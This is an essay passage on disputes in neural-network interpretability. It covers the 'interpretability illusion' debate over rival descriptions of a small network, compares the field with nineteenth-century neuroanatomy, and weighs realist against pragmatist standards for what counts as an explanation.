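Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that the formal test for illusions also condemns H₃, the answer everyone considers correct. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the interventions there changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. And they pointed out that the small network can be read in another way, as

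x − x + x.

On this reading, the equal mix of H₁ and H₂ contributes x, their difference contributes −x, and H₃ contributes x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent but find it implausible that real models are full of parts that cancel exactly.

Experiments on the two directions cannot settle this. Copying H₃ from the other run changes the output to 5, just as copying the equal mix does. Removing H₃ makes the output 0. Removing the equal mix does too, because the remaining −x and x cancel. If a researcher removes H₁ and H₂ together, the output stays at x. Makelov's side can take this to show that H₁ and H₂ do nothing, while Wu's side can answer that the researcher has removed x and −x at once. Both sides can predict every result, and they differ only over which directions to count as parts. The account with H₃ alone is simpler, which makes it better for most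 purposes, but it predicts no additional results.

Researchers had noticed that copying a learned direction sometimes changes the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

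In one small model reading film reviews, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of swapping the entire review. The usual training rewards a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the review, most of the excess disappeared, so the usual training had caused most of it. But their check cannot decide between H₃ and the equal mix in the case of the three units, because each has exactly the effect of the whole state.

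### The comparison with nerve tissue

| | Nerve tissue under the light microscope | Artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can see | A few per cent of cells with the black reaction | Every unit and every weight |
| Limit of resolution | About 200 nanometres, ten times the width of the synaptic cleft | None that matters |
| Shared material | Golgi and Cajal drew from different slides | Anyone with the weights can study an exact copy |
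| Effect of preparation | Fixing and staining alter the tissue | Reading a value changes nothing |
| Intervention | Cutting a nerve, which is hard to undo | Changing any value and restoring it |
| Obvious units | Cells, once their membranes are visible | Units, directions, regions or circuits |

Anatomists needed a better microscope, but researchers who study neural networks can already measure every weight and activation exactly. Some of their disagreements come from too few experiments, as in the example with two copies of X, and more experiments can resolve those. The dispute over the three units is about how to divide up the network, so more precise measurements would not resolve it.

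The neuron doctrine includes the claims that neurons do not fuse and that each neuron is a functional unit. The second claim, which electron micrographs could not settle, is a closer parallel to the current disputes.

Researchers with full access to a network still face some of the problems that anatomists had. A language model can receive far more texts than anyone could test, so researchers generalise from a sample of inputs, as anatomists did from a sample of cells. Interventions can also create artificial conditions, as a fixative can. No input to the copying network produces the state (3, 2, 1), but none produces (1, 0, 5) either, which is the state after a researcher copies H₃. An unnatural state is therefore a reason for caution, not proof of an artifact.

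### One true mechanism or several useful descriptions

Some researchers hold that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this view makes identifiability more important, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Others judge an explanation by how well it lets them predict and control the network, so they can accept several at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

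The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had long before made a similar argument that if computing is defined loosely enough, it is trivially easy for a physical system to count as running a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of this argument. They accept its conclusion in a minimal sense, but deny that every algorithm that maps onto a network explains it well. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases.

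They illustrate this with a child who uses two shapes and two faces to do the matching task that Sutter's small network learned, and succeeds. If she has learned a general method, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the explanation that she learned a general method was wrong or too broad, however well it fitted the first test. By this standard, the flexible mapping that failed on new names was a poor explanation of the language model.

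Control alone is a weaker test of an explanation. Makelov and colleagues argue that an engineer can change a model's answer to a factual question by editing a layer that does not store the fact, because the edit activates a dormant pathway. Such an edit may be good enough if the goal is only to change the answer, but it would mislead someone trying to find where the model stores the fact.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers measure their understanding by whether they can predict how training will turn out, correct it while it is under way, and eventually design it. They add that success at these is not enough, because a curve fitted to past training runs can predict well without explaining anything. They also argue that researchers should say which details they want to explain. Researchers who average over random starting points, for example, have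 already chosen to treat differences between runs as noise.

A realist and a pragmatist could still agree on most of the experiments worth doing, such as trying new inputs, new interventions and further training. They would disagree about explanations that survive all of these equally well. The XOR network soon leaves them with such explanations because it has only four possible inputs. Its rival explanations can differ only in what they predict about untried interventions or about how the network would change with more training.
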